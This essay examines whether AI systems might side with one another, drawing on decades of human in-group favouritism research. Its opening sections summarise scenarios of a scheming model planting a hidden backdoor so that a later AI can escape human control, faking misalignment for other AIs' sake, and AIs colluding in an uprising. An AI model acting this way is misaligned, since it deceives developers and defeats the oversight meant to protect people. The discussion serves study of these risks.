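# Would AI Systems Side with Each Other? What Research on Human Group Identity Suggests

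## The question and the terms it needs

In-group favouritism is the habit of treating members of one's own group better than other people only because they belong to it. An in-group is any group that a person counts themselves in, and an out-group is any group that they do not. Psychologists have studied the habit closely since the early 1970s, when experiments suggested that strangers will favour one another because they share a trivial label. Historians are just as familiar with the opposite pattern, in which workers, believers and compatriots who share a great deal still abandon each other when their interests diverge. People have long asked how often a shared category outweighs diverging interests among humans, and researchers have begun to ask the same question about AI systems.

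The AI version starts from misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system might behave well during training in order to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer in his book-length report *Scheming AIs* (2023). His definition also covers a system that seeks power for "some other AIs" rather than for itself. For instance, a model with no prospect of escaping human control might still help a later model escape by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in code that the later model could use.

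Carlsmith gives several reasons why it might do so. It might expect the escaped model to repay the favour, or expect the two models to want much the same things because developers train their models in similar ways. It might also care about AIs as a group, and want them in power because they are AIs. Group loyalty doesn't require similar goals or any assurance of repayment, which is hard to get from a model that may not exist yet.

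This matters most when the systems' other goals differ. Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier laboratory that foresees an AI uprising within a few years. The model also foresees a crowd of AIs with other values competing for the spoils, so its own share might be small or nothing, and it has that much less to gain from scheming. Differences between AI systems protect people here. Loyalty to AIs as such would remove the protection, because the model would count the uprising a success whichever AI came out on top. It might even give up its own goals. Carlsmith notes that a schemer of this kind could fake a misleading form of misalignment, with the result that developers never deploy any system with its goals, if the trick helped AIs in general. (Some writers expect AIs with different goals to ally out of plain self-interest, as in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying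 Against Humans*, but that argument needs no group feeling at all.)

Carlsmith gives the loyalty story little weight. Almost any ambitious long-term goal could give a system a reason to seek power, and he asks why anyone should single out a goal as specific as loyalty to AIs. Part of his argument in its favour is an analogy with people, who often form tribes based on very broad similarities, sometimes with little regard for what the tribe stands for. He adds that the analogy risks anthropomorphism unless someone can explain why the causes of the human behaviour would also operate in AI.

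Given that caution, we need to know what makes people side with a category before asking whether the same thing is present in a machine. Studying people is also relevant more directly, because language models learn from what people write. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of how readily models conform to a group, concludes that their identity bias most probably comes from training text full of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders.

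### How thin a category can be

A thin category is a grouping whose members share a label but little or no common history, goals, acquaintance or organisation. People whose surnames begin with M are an example. The economists Goette, Huffman and Meier point out that real groups typically involve more than a label, because members of close-knit teams and communities also have friendships and intense contact with each other. When a platoon sticks together, it is hard to tell how much of the loyalty is to the category "our platoon" and how much is to the particular people in it.

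Thinness comes in degrees, and Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, varied it by changing how many of four markers a group's members shared with a participant: a preference for paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, a university, attendance at the same online session, and membership of the same three-person team in a short task. In the main task, 376 participants in Germany each rolled a die sixty times. A rule set who should receive tokens for each outcome, but nobody else could see the rolls, so participants could bend the rule without being caught. They bent it in favour of their own group. A group that shared two markers with them, one of them the university, got about what the rule prescribed, though only after participants had read the instructions a second time. A group that shared a single marker did no better than a group that shared none, whichever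 marker it was.

This is one study of students with small sums at stake, and the tokens formed a fixed pot, so giving more to one group left less for another. Still, it suggests that a shared label alone can have no effect when people have closer ties. AI systems have closer ties too. Two instances of a model (two running copies of it) share everything that training produced. Models in the same family, the set that one developer makes under one name, share a developer and much of their training. Models from rival developers share the label "AI" and whatever similarity comes from learning from much the same text, which could be considerable. Carlsmith expects models from different laboratories to resemble each other in their values much more than they resemble any given human. If he is right, models from rival developers have more in common than the label "AI" alone implies.

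### Three things that go by the name of loyalty

Solidarity means accepting a setback to one's own aims for the sake of fellow group members. Override occurs when group membership leads someone to act against their own interests overall. A young worker who strikes for two months, partly for her colleagues and partly because the new contract will pay her more for thirty years, shows solidarity without override. A colleague who retires next month and will gain nothing from the contract, but strikes anyway, shows override.

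Much of the confusion about group loyalty comes from running together three grades of it.

The mildest form is a preference that costs the chooser nothing. For example, someone divides money between two strangers, keeps none of it either way, and gives a little more to the one in her own group. The classic minimal group experiments, which sort strangers by a trivial criterion, take this form. Chen and Li (2008) review these experiments in *Group Identity and Social Preferences* and list their defining conditions, one of which is that the chooser's own interest has no bearing on her choices. They remark that this is the condition economic life is least likely to meet.

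Helping group members at a cost to oneself is a stronger form of favoritism. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes a study by Turner in which people divided money or points between themselves and an anonymous person. They kept relatively less when that person belonged to their own minimal group, so some people will give up something for a person who merely shares their group label. Chen and Li cite a weaker result from Eckel and Grossman, who used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Team membership alone did not overcome self-interest, but joint problem-solving and similar exercises raised cooperation.

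The strongest grade is siding with the group against one's own main aims, as when a conscript fights in a war that he hates and believes will ruin him. Laboratory payments are too small to reach this grade, so the evidence for it has to come mostly from strikes, wars and national movements. The most worrying AI scenario requires this grade, because a system would have to give up its own long-term goal so that AIs with other goals could rule. That is very different from rating another model's essay a little too kindly.

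People can favour their own group when it is free without being willing to pay to do so. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) separately measured how people trade off their own payoff against a fellow member's, and how they divide money between a fellow member and an outsider when their own payoff is not affected. Of 2,156 measurements over five studies, 29% came from people who put themselves first but mildly favoured the insider when it was free. Another 43% came from people who were generous and treated insiders and outsiders about equally. Free favouritism is therefore weak evidence that someone will pay to favour an insider. But the two can rise together. *"Do the Right Thing" for Whom?* (2020) found more of both when the experimenters grouped people by shared moral preferences than when they grouped them by other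 preferences.

### Social identity theory

The best-known explanation of why a label might matter at all comes from Tajfel and Turner's 1979 chapter. They wrote it to supplement an older view, associated with the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, that groups clash because their interests clash. The minimal group results did not fit that view, since people discriminated even when no interests were at stake.

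Tajfel and Turner's account, social identity theory, has three steps. People first sort themselves and others into categories. They then identify with some of these categories, so that being a nurse, for example, becomes part of how a woman sees herself. Finally, they compare their groups with others, as when nurses compare themselves with doctors on kindness to patients. Tajfel and Turner assumed that people want to think well of themselves. If part of their self-image comes from their groups, they will want those groups to compare well, and favouring fellow members is one way to achieve this, even if no one gains money from it. Because the difference between the groups is what matters, people may accept a smaller gain for their own group if it leaves the other further behind, and Tajfel and Turner reported such choices.

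Tajfel and Turner did not think that every label would do this. Members must see the group as part of who they are. Being classed together by other people is not enough, although Tajfel and Turner allowed that a classification on which everyone else agrees can become a powerful cause of self-definition in the long run. The situation must also offer some valued attribute on which to compare the groups, and this varies by place. Language marked people off sharply in Wales and Belgium, and skin colour did so more in the United States than in Hong Kong. Members must also regard the out-group as worth comparing themselves with. The condition about self-definition is the difficult one to apply to AI systems. Developers, users and journalists all class them together as AI, but on this theory nothing follows until the systems class themselves that way and doing so affects their behaviour.

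Membership also doesn't guarantee loyalty when a group compares badly with others. Members of a low-ranked group may try to leave it or to raise its standing. Tajfel and Turner also reviewed much research in which members of subordinate groups, including French Canadians and New Zealand Maoris, belittled their own group and looked up to the dominant one. That pattern was already breaking down when they wrote, as such groups came to reject the low opinion of themselves they had absorbed.

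Later researchers have largely given up the claim that favouring one's group raises one's self-esteem, for lack of evidence. Another idea has lasted better, that people belong to many groups at once and the situation determines which membership is active. Turner and others built it into a successor called self-categorisation theory. Chen and Li illustrate it with a study by Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady, who gave a maths test to Asian-American women. Those who had first filled in a questionnaire about their Asian identity scored highest, and those who had answered questions about being women scored lowest, in line with the stereotype attached to each. Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success, and a test score does not measure loyalty, but the broader point does not rest on one study. A Scottish Catholic nurse may act as a Scot on Saturday and as a nurse on Monday, so a question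 about whether she will side with her group also has to specify which group and in what situation.

### Keeping account of the reasons

A single inequality helps to keep the possible reasons for helping apart. It is a bookkeeping device and makes no claim about what goes on in anyone's head. Suppose that A can help B, a fellow member of some group. A helps when

w·b + p·r + s > c

Here b is the benefit to B, and w is the weight A gives that benefit because the two share a group. The expected return is p·r, where p is the chance that B or other members help A in return and r is the size of that help. The penalty A avoids by being loyal is s, and c is how much helping B sets back A's own aims.

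The weight w should exclude general kindness, which can be mistaken for loyalty. Böhm and colleagues write a person's satisfaction as u = x + α·x_i + γ·x_o, where x is their own payoff, x_i that of an in-group member and x_o that of an outsider. Someone who would do as much for an outsider as for an in-group member has α = γ and shows no favouritism, however generous they are. The weight w therefore corresponds to the gap α − γ. Likewise, c excludes whatever A would do for an outsider anyway.

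This example uses b = 10, c = 4 and w = 0.1. The value of w is only a rough estimate, based on an experiment reported in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025). People choosing between payoffs in that experiment weighted their own roughly nine times as heavily as their counterpart's, which gives the other person a weight of about 0.11. The two people did not share a group, and a third of the choosers put a negative weight on the other's payoff, so 0.1 may well be too high for the extra weight that a group label adds.

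With these numbers w·b is 1, which is less than the cost of 4, so A does not help. The label alone would be enough only if w exceeded 0.4. If A also has an even chance of a return worth 7, the expected return is 3.5, which is still less than the cost, so A's own interests don't justify helping. Adding the 1 from shared membership brings the total to 4.5, and A helps. This is override, because A would not have helped without the label. If the return were worth 10, the expected return would be 5, and A would help even without the label.

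The three grades of loyalty differ in c. At c = 0, any positive w is enough. At c = 0.5, the label alone is still enough. If helping would wreck A's main aim, with c = 40, say, w would have to be above 4, so A would have to care about B's gain more than four times as much as its own. But the ratio of B's gain to A's loss matters as much as the size of w. At w = 0.1, the label alone is enough whenever B gains more than ten times what A loses. A helper might lose very little by leaving a hidden backdoor, and the model that escapes through it might gain an enormous amount.

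Four views of why people side with their group emphasize different terms of this sum. Those who think a bare label is enough rely on w·b. Economists call this a preference-based account, which *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* takes to mean that membership changes what people want for one another. Others emphasize p·r. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues held that people help insiders because they expect repayment from the group, a rule of thumb that *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) calls a group heuristic. Chen and Li reviewed the dispute between these two accounts and found no definitive answer.

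Those who think interests divide wide categories focus on c, because members of a wider category have more conflicting aims and more cross-cutting ties, meaning loyalties or interests that link them to members of other groups. The last view emphasises institutions and threats. Organisations that punish disloyalty raise s, and so does open conflict. Tajfel and Turner observed that the more intense a conflict between groups, the more opprobrium attaches to the word "traitor". A threat can also create common fate, in which what happens to one member tends to happen to all, and then refusing to help B also harms A.

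## The view that a bare label is enough

On the view that a bare label is enough, w is above zero for almost any category that people notice, however little its members share. The evidence begins with experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel ran on schoolboys in Bristol around 1970. Tajfel planned to strip a group of every feature that might explain favouritism, then restore the features one at a time until favouritism appeared, but the boys showed favouritism before he had restored any of them.

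### The Bristol experiments

Sixty-four boys aged fourteen and fifteen took part in the first experiment, eight at a time. They came from the same house of the same school, so they already knew each other. The experimenters said they were studying visual judgement, flashed clusters of dots on a screen, and asked each boy to estimate how many there were. They told some boys that the groups would separate those who guessed too high from those who guessed too low, and told others that the groups would separate accurate guessers from inaccurate ones, but they sorted everyone at random. Each boy learned his own group in private and could not know which of his friends were in it.

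Each boy then worked through a set of payoff matrices. A matrix had two rows of numbers, and the boy chose one column. The top number in that column went to one boy and the bottom number to another, in tenths of a penny. The chooser knew the recipients only by code number and group, and he was never one of them. His own pay depended on what the other boys gave him.

According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the two recipients were both from the chooser's group, both from the other group, or one from each. When both came from the same group, whichever it was, the boys divided the money fairly. When one came from each, a large majority gave more to the boy in their own group. The two numbers in a column were never equal, but every column had a mirror image elsewhere in the matrix, so the layout didn't force a boy to favour his own group.

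Tajfel concluded in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) that people can discriminate without a history of hostility or a social conflict. But the boys in his experiments had an indirect stake, because each boy's payment depended on other boys' choices. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes a later version in which favouritism disappeared when choosers received a fixed sum instead.

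### Reading a choice from a matrix

A boy who gives his own side more might want his fellow member to have more money, or he might want his group to beat the other one, even if his fellow member gets less money as a result. The next experiment could distinguish these motives. The boys judged twelve paintings by two foreign painters, and the experimenters randomly assigned them to a "Klee group" and a "Kandinsky group". The new matrices had thirteen columns, and the middle column paid both recipients the same. In the matrix below, the amounts in the top row go to a member of the chooser's own group.

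| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Other group | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

A boy who cares about fairness picks column 7, which gives each recipient 13 units. Column 13 gives the highest total, 44 units, and the most to the fellow member, 19, but it gives the outsider 25. The fellow member gets more than the outsider only in columns 1 to 6. His lead is greatest in column 1, where he gets 7 and the outsider gets 1, but he also gets twelve units, or 1.2 pence, less than in column 13. Wanting the fellow member to earn more cannot explain choosing column 1. Column 6 is a milder form of the same trade. The fellow member gets 12, one unit less than in an equal split but one more than the outsider.

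A boy who wants the most for his own group and a boy who wants the most for everyone would both pick column 13 of this matrix, so it cannot distinguish them. They would choose differently in another matrix, where the fellow member's payment falls from 19 to 7 across the columns while the other recipient's rises from 1 to 25. The first boy would pick the column that pays 19 and 1, which gives his fellow member the most, and the second would pick the column that pays 7 and 25, which gives the two recipients the most combined.

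A single choice might also reflect a habit such as picking columns on the right, so the experimenters presented each matrix twice, swapping the groups between the rows the second time. If the outsider is in the top row of the matrix above, column 13 pays him 19 and pays the fellow member 25, which makes it the best column for the fellow member, for the two recipients together and for the lead. Someone who doesn't care about the lead has no reason to change columns between the two versions, while someone who does will choose further to the left in the original. If he picks column 10 in the swapped version and column 6 in the original, he has moved four columns for the sake of the lead, so his "pull score" for maximum difference is 4 out of a possible 12. *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* describes a set of three such pairs of matrices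 that later researchers use.

Tajfel and three colleagues reported the results in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). The boys' wish to maximise the total payout had no significant effect on how they divided the money. Their wish to maximise their own group's profit did have an effect, and their wish to maximise the difference between the groups had the clearest effect. Fairness also influenced them, and their choices tended to fall between an equal split and the column that most favoured their own group.

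### Random groups, and no groups at all

The boys in the painting experiment could have been responding to similarity rather than to a label. A boy who believed that he preferred Klee might have expected other admirers of Klee to be his kind of person. Michael Billig and Tajfel tested the two explanations separately in 1973, in *Social Categorization and Similarity in Intergroup Behaviour*. They told some boys that a coin toss had decided their groups, and told others that they shared a taste in paintings with certain recipients, without mentioning groups. The boys in the coin-toss groups still favoured their own side, while a shared taste without groups had a much weaker effect. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, quotes their conclusion that the word "group" in the instructions was enough to change radically how the boys understood the situation.

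Ramsey himself has cast doubt on this. He and Eliane Deschrijver published *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (2025), which kept the trivial sorting and the money matrices but removed the groups. Participants learned only whether another person's arbitrary choice or coin toss matched their own. In the coin experiment, 238 people in the UK completed this version and another 238 completed the classic version with groups, and the two versions produced a similar pattern of favouritism. In a simpler task, people gave 43.1% more money to those who matched them on something arbitrary than to those who did not.

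If this is right, people need even less than a group label to show favouritism. But the result is hard for social identity theory to explain, because the participants had no group from which to draw a self-image. It also ties favouritism less closely to any particular group boundary. A person who favours a stranger whose coin landed the same way as theirs could just as easily favour a member of the other group who matches them in some other respect. Ramsey adds that he and Deschrijver do not think groups are unimportant or that differences between individuals explain everything.

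### How the finding has held up

By the mid-1980s, Lemyre had counted more than twenty experiments supporting the claim that, under certain conditions, merely sorting people into groups is enough to produce favouritism. More recently, in *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas judged the finding relatively reliable. They rely on Pechar and Kranton's 2017 meta-analysis (a review that compares the results of many studies), which covers more than four decades of work.

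The size of the effect varies a good deal. Favouritism grows when experimenters make membership more prominent in people's minds, for instance by telling them they chose their group or giving its members a common fate. It also grows when experimenters remind people of loyalty or competition, or describe the other group as immoral, and it shrinks when they emphasise equality. The evidence on some other factors conflicts. For example, high-status groups discriminate more than low-status ones in some studies and less in others.

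The strongest modern case for the view comes from research on children. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, points out that children favour groups an experimenter has just invented, and that this bias appears early in development. The children have had no chance to learn about these groups, so Dunham argues that rich social learning cannot be the cause and that humans are powerfully predisposed to favour their own side. The argument rules out learning about the particular group, but it is less clear that it rules out learning about groups in general, because a five-year-old has already played on teams and heard many stories about taking sides.

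Most adult participants have been white, middle-class university students in rich countries, so evidence from elsewhere is valuable. In 2014, Falk and colleagues found a stronger bias in the United States than in Japan. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, used webcams to track people's eye movements while they made their choices. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that this study found favouritism in every country, and that a society's individualism and the uncertainty of its institutions helped to predict how much. Bias towards an invented group may not predict bias towards a real one. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* is a plan for a large study in many countries that would test this by comparing bias towards invented groups with bias towards first cousins and fellow nationals.

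People also differ in how readily they favour their own group. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, suggest that this tendency may explain bias better than the history or nature of the division does. If so, a modest average bias could come from a mix of people who favour any group they are put in and people who favour none.

The number of groups may also matter. *The minimal group paradigm*, a preliminary study that sorted people into three minimal groups instead of two, found no discrimination. It suggests that two groups are especially likely to evoke a contrast between "us" and "them", and that a third group blurs the contrast. In real societies, people often discriminate against several out-groups at once, so this limit may apply only to groups as minimal as these.

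*Manufacturing Pessimism* raises a more basic objection to the method. People normally divide things according to merit, need, past favours or prior contact. The experimenters removed all of these, then gave participants matrices that emphasised the difference between the groups. Participants usually know they are in an experiment, and they may use the label because they guess someone expects them to. Outside the laboratory they would know more about the recipients, and social norms would discourage open partiality. The objection has force against the classic matrices, where participants lose no money by doing what the experimenter seems to want, but it has less force when favouring their group costs them their own money.

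### What the label is worth in money

Chen and Li sorted some participants by their preference for Klee or Kandinsky and others openly at random. Goette and colleagues note that random sorting has an advantage over studies of ethnic groups or clans, because any difference in behaviour must come from membership itself. Chen and Li's participants then played short two-person games for money. In many of them, the player who moved second had to choose between a larger payment for themselves and a larger one for the other player.

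Chen and Li assumed that each player puts some weight on the other person's payoff and the rest on their own. They let the weight depend on whether the player was ahead or behind, and on whether the other person was a fellow member. Players who were ahead put a weight of about 0.32 on an outsider's payoff and about 0.47 on a fellow member's, a 47% increase in what Chen and Li call charity. Players who were behind put a weight of about −0.11 on an outsider's payoff, meaning that they would give up a little of their own payoff to lower the outsider's. Chen and Li call this envy, and it fell by 93% when the other person was a fellow member. Players were also 19% more likely to reward a fellow member than an outsider for good behaviour, and 13% less likely to punish a fellow member for bad behaviour.

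These weights need converting before they can serve as w in the inequality w·b + p·r + s > c, because the inequality measures everything against the helper's own payoff. A player who puts 0.474 on a fellow member's payoff has 0.526 left for their own, so they value a dollar for the fellow member at 0.474/0.526, or about 90 cents of their own. For an outsider the figure is 0.323/0.677, or about 48 cents. Membership therefore adds about 0.42 to w. The same conversion applies to the weights for a player who is behind.

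| Player's position | Value of a dollar for an outsider | Value of a dollar for a fellow member | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the other person | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Behind the other person | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

In the earlier example, where b was 10 and c was 4, the label alone was enough only if w exceeded 0.4. For a helper who is better off than the person she helps, the weighted benefit is 4.2, just above the cost of 4. For a helper who is worse off, it is only 0.9. The example's rough figure of 0.1 for w is therefore about right for people who are behind but much too low for people who are ahead.

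Even so, 0.42 is probably too high for a bare label, because members of most of Chen and Li's groups also had a slight tie to each other. Before the games, they chatted online and helped each other work out who had painted two further pictures.

### Helping one's own and hurting others

The Bristol boys were willing to lower a fellow member's pay to widen the gap with outsiders, which looks more like rivalry than kindness. The term w·b cannot explain this, because the fellow member ends up with less. A wish to see outsiders do badly would need its own term.

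Marilynn Brewer argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) that attachment to one's own group does not require hostility towards others. Much discrimination happens because people reserve their trust and sympathy for their own group. A manager who hires only his friends, for instance, may have nothing against the other applicants.

In 2008, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv tested the distinction with a game in which people could help their own group without harming the other. Each member of a small group received some money, which they could keep or put into either of two pools. Both pools cost the giver the same and helped fellow members by the same amount, but one also took money from the other group, so anyone who contributed could hurt outsiders at no extra cost. Almost all the contributions went into the pool that harmed nobody. When members could talk beforehand, they gave more to the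 harmless pool but no more to the harmful one.

This is hard to reconcile with the Bristol boys' preference for maximum difference. The matrices may partly explain the conflict, because they put helping one's own side and outdoing the other side on a single scale, so the boys could not do one without the other. Halevy and colleagues' participants were also spending their own money, which may have made them think of the exercise less as a contest. Their game seems the better guide to what people want when they can choose freely.

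The same reluctance to do harm appears in experiments where people have only unpleasant things to hand out. In the 1990s Amélie Mummendey, Sabine Otten and their colleagues asked people to divide things such as bursts of noise between their own group and another. Favouritism weakened and often disappeared, although it could return when people belonged to a small or low-status group. Later evidence is mixed. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, Pechar and Kranton found that a few studies confirmed the difference between rewards and harms, while others found no such pattern.

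People who help insiders can do a great deal of damage without wanting to hurt anyone, because what benefits an insider may harm an outsider. The experiments on harm suggest that people hesitate to inflict harm that is direct and obvious. They give less reason to expect hesitation when the harm is a distant side effect of a favour.

### Whether the label has met a serious interest

None of these studies tested whether a group label outweighs a serious personal interest. The Bristol boys' choices did not affect their own pay, and participants in the games run by Chen and Li and by Halevy and colleagues gave up only small sums.

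*The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* comes closest to testing a clash of interests inside a minimal group. Its first study gave Tajfel's matrices to 139 people, most of them women in their early twenties, and made about half of them compete with members of their own group over what they would receive. This competition weakened their favouritism towards the group. The result seriously limits the view that a bare label is enough, since members who share only a label and have different goals will often be competitors.

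Chen and Li's weights also imply implausible generosity when applied to large sums. Suppose a woman is richer than a stranger who shares her taste in painting, and would remain richer whatever she did. If she values each dollar of his at 90 cents of her own, she would give up nearly $9,000 so that he could have $10,000. Under the weight for outsiders, she would give up more than $4,500 to do the same for one of them. Hardly anyone would do either. The weights must shrink as the sums grow, or else they describe only how people treat money that an experimenter has just handed them. No one in these studies measured how quickly w shrinks. If it falls to 0.01, the label alone will lead people to help only when the recipient gains more than a hundred times what the helper gives up.

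If this view holds for AI systems, a model will favour other AIs over humans once a situation draws a plain contrast between the two, even when the other AIs come from rival developers and have different goals. It would do favours that require little or no sacrifice, such as giving another model's work a kinder assessment, and would do fewer of them where the AIs are competing with each other or where several rival model families blur the contrast. The view gives little reason to expect a system to give up its main goal for the label, though the system could still do a favour that requires as little sacrifice as the hidden backdoor.

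## The view that people favour their group because they expect a return

On this view, people use a shared label as a clue to who will return a favour, so two strangers who share one may treat each other well without caring about each other. A traveller may lend money to a member of her own church because she thinks he is more likely to pay her back, even if she feels no warmer towards him than towards anyone else on the train. In the inequality w·b + p·r + s > c, this view explains favouritism by the expected return, p·r, and w can be zero.

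In the earlier example, helping B gives B 10 and leaves A 4 worse off. If a returned favour would be worth 10 to A, and A thinks a stranger has a 20% chance of returning it and a fellow member a 50% chance, the expected return is 2 from the stranger and 5 from the member. Only the member's expected return is more than 4, so A helps the member and refuses the stranger, even though A cares about both equally. An onlooker would probably call this loyalty, but it isn't override, because helping the member serves A's own interests.

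### The group as a place where favours circulate

Toshio Yamagishi, who did most to develop this view, started by distinguishing two kinds of exchange. In direct exchange, you get something from a partner only if you give that partner something. Yamagishi notes in *The group heuristic* that many animals do this, but that only humans take part in generalised exchange, where the person who repays a favour need not be the one who received it. For example, a villager helps to mend one neighbour's roof, and years later a different neighbour lends her a horse.

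Generalised exchange is easy to exploit because a person can keep accepting help without ever giving any. It survives if people help only those who take part and exclude those who take without giving, and group membership marks whom to help. Yamagishi and his colleagues called their account bounded generalised reciprocity. In this account, people expect more help from members of their group than from outsiders, and they help members partly to avoid being excluded themselves.

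On this account, a shared feature matters much less than the interaction it suggests. In *Ingroup cooperation and the social exchange heuristic*, Kiyonari and Yamagishi point out that people in an airport waiting area have something in common but are hardly a group. Interaction, real or imagined, makes a group. Including imagined interaction is important because members of a minimal group never meet, and their group ends with the experiment. Participants who favour each other in the hope of a return are therefore making a mistake. Yamagishi's explanation is that they apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where groups last and people hear how others have behaved.

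Such a rule could easily benefit the person who follows it. Suppose that helping means giving up 4 units of benefit, and that losing one's place in the group would mean losing 40 units of future help. On average, refusing then loses more than it saves whenever the chance that it will lead to exclusion is above one in ten. Someone who can't tell when that chance is zero may do best to help by default, and will sometimes help when no return is possible.

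People also seem to repay a favour from one person by helping other members of that person's group. *Humans reciprocate intentional harm discriminating against group peers* reports an experiment in which participants played a trust game, where one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. Senders whose partners had returned more later gave more to other members of the partner's group, and this effect was about half as large as their direct repayment of the partner. The players who received the money showed no such pattern.

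### Taking the return away

Experimenters can test this view by keeping people in labelled groups but removing any return from their own group. Rabbie, Schot and Visser (1989), in *Social identity theory*, argued that the boys in Tajfel's experiments were trying to earn as much as possible. The boys' pay came from one another, so it made sense for each to treat his fellow members as partners and expect them to do the same. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016) describes how Rabbie's team tested this. The team told some participants that they would receive only what their own group gave them, others that they would receive only what the other group gave them, and the rest that they would receive what both groups gave them. Participants gave most to whichever group they depended on, so those who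 depended on the other group favoured it over their own.

This is a serious problem for the view that a label alone is enough, because participants had a group label in all three conditions and only the source of the money differed. Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn found a related result by giving participants false reports about earlier rounds. Participants stopped favouring their own group when they believed the other group had favoured them, and favoured it more when they believed their own group had done so.

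The fixed-payment experiment mentioned in the last section belongs to the same line of work. In *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993) called the boys' behaviour a "quasi-strategy", meaning a plan that looks self-interested but cannot succeed. A boy in the Klee group who gives more to other Klee boys does not change his own earnings, because the others make their choices without seeing his. He may still feel that he is doing his part in an arrangement that will benefit him. With a fixed payment he would have no such benefit to expect, which may be why favouritism disappeared in that experiment.

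Yamagishi, Jin and Kiyonari used a subtler test in 1999, the prisoner's dilemma. In this game two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The experimenters varied who knew what about the players' groups. Suppose you know your partner is in the Klee group, as you are, but your partner doesn't know your group. This makes no difference if you simply like helping Klee people. But if you help because you expect Klee people to look after their own, you lose your reason to favour this partner, who has no reason to count you as one of them. In a partial replication with 73 participants, people who believed that their partner didn't know their group cooperated no more with insiders than with outsiders.

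The replication also complicates the theory, because expecting the partner to cooperate was not enough alone to make participants cooperate more. The researchers concluded that when both people know they belong to the same group, they see the situation as one in which members help each other. This explanation is less precise than the idea of a calculated return, and harder to test.

Yamagishi and Kiyonari then had the players move in turn. The first player knew that the second would see the choice before responding, and first players cooperated as much with outsiders as with insiders. Yamagishi and Kiyonari explain this by saying that a visible first move allows direct exchange, so players have less need to rely on the vaguer hope that group members will help each other. If this explanation is right, a reliable way for outsiders to repay each other can replace group favouritism.

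### How large the effect is

These experiments mostly involved small numbers of students, so the pattern across many studies matters more than any single result. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu's meta-analysis of 212 experiments, *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), found that people cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders. The difference was small to medium, which by the usual convention means roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ from one another).

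As Yamagishi's theory predicts, the gap is larger when the players depend on each other, when both know the other's group rather than only one, and when they choose at the same time rather than in turn. It also comes from helping insiders rather than from a wish to harm outsiders. But the gap only shrinks when these conditions are absent, whereas favouritism disappeared altogether in several of Yamagishi's own experiments.

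Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) looked for the same behaviour on a much larger scale in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, an online experiment with 18,411 people. Each participant made twelve decisions, with a new partner each time and no feedback. They had ten units of money, each worth two and a half minutes of the average wage in their country, and whatever they gave away doubled in value for the partner. The partner was sometimes a compatriot, sometimes a foreigner and sometimes a person of unstated nationality. For most participants the money was hypothetical, but real payments made no difference in the three countries where the researchers tested them.

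People gave more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries, averaging 0.22 standard deviations. If the gifts followed a bell curve, a random gift to a compatriot would be larger than a random gift to someone else about 56% of the time. The difference varied little with a country's wealth, religion or rule of law. People in the same country differed far more from each other than countries did.

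Participants also expected more from compatriots than from others, and those with this expectation favoured compatriots more. This fits the expected-return view, although the researchers asked about expectations after each decision, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Another result counts against this view. In half of the decisions, participants knew that the researchers would publish their choices online under a pseudonym. Publicity made them more generous to everyone, but their favouritism towards compatriots was about the same as in private. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) had also found that concern for reputation increased cooperation with insiders and outsiders alike.

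Romano and colleagues count this as evidence against the idea that people favour their group to gain a good reputation within it. But the test may not be very demanding. Anyone in the world can read a pseudonym on a website, so this publicity gives people no special reason to please their compatriots. A stronger test would show the choices only to fellow nationals, who could then decide how to treat the giver.

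### Liking and expecting in Kampala

Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) used an audience of that more local kind in an experiment in Uganda. *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* examines why ethnically mixed neighbourhoods often struggle to organise things like rubbish collection and night patrols. One possible explanation is that members of an ethnic group care more about each other's welfare. Another is that they expect each other to do their share and to punish anyone who doesn't. The researchers recruited 300 people at random from a poor district of Kampala where ethnicity matters a great deal in daily life.

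In one game, each participant could divide ten 100-shilling coins, worth about a day's income in total, in any way among themselves and two other people whose photographs they could see. In another, they had two 500-shilling coins and could not give both to the same person, so they often had to favour somebody. About 40% of participants always kept one of the large coins for themselves, and the researchers called them egoists. Everyone played both games in two versions. In one, the recipients couldn't see who was giving, and in the other, the giver's photograph appeared on everyone's screen.

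| Game | Giver unseen | Giver seen |
|---|---|---|
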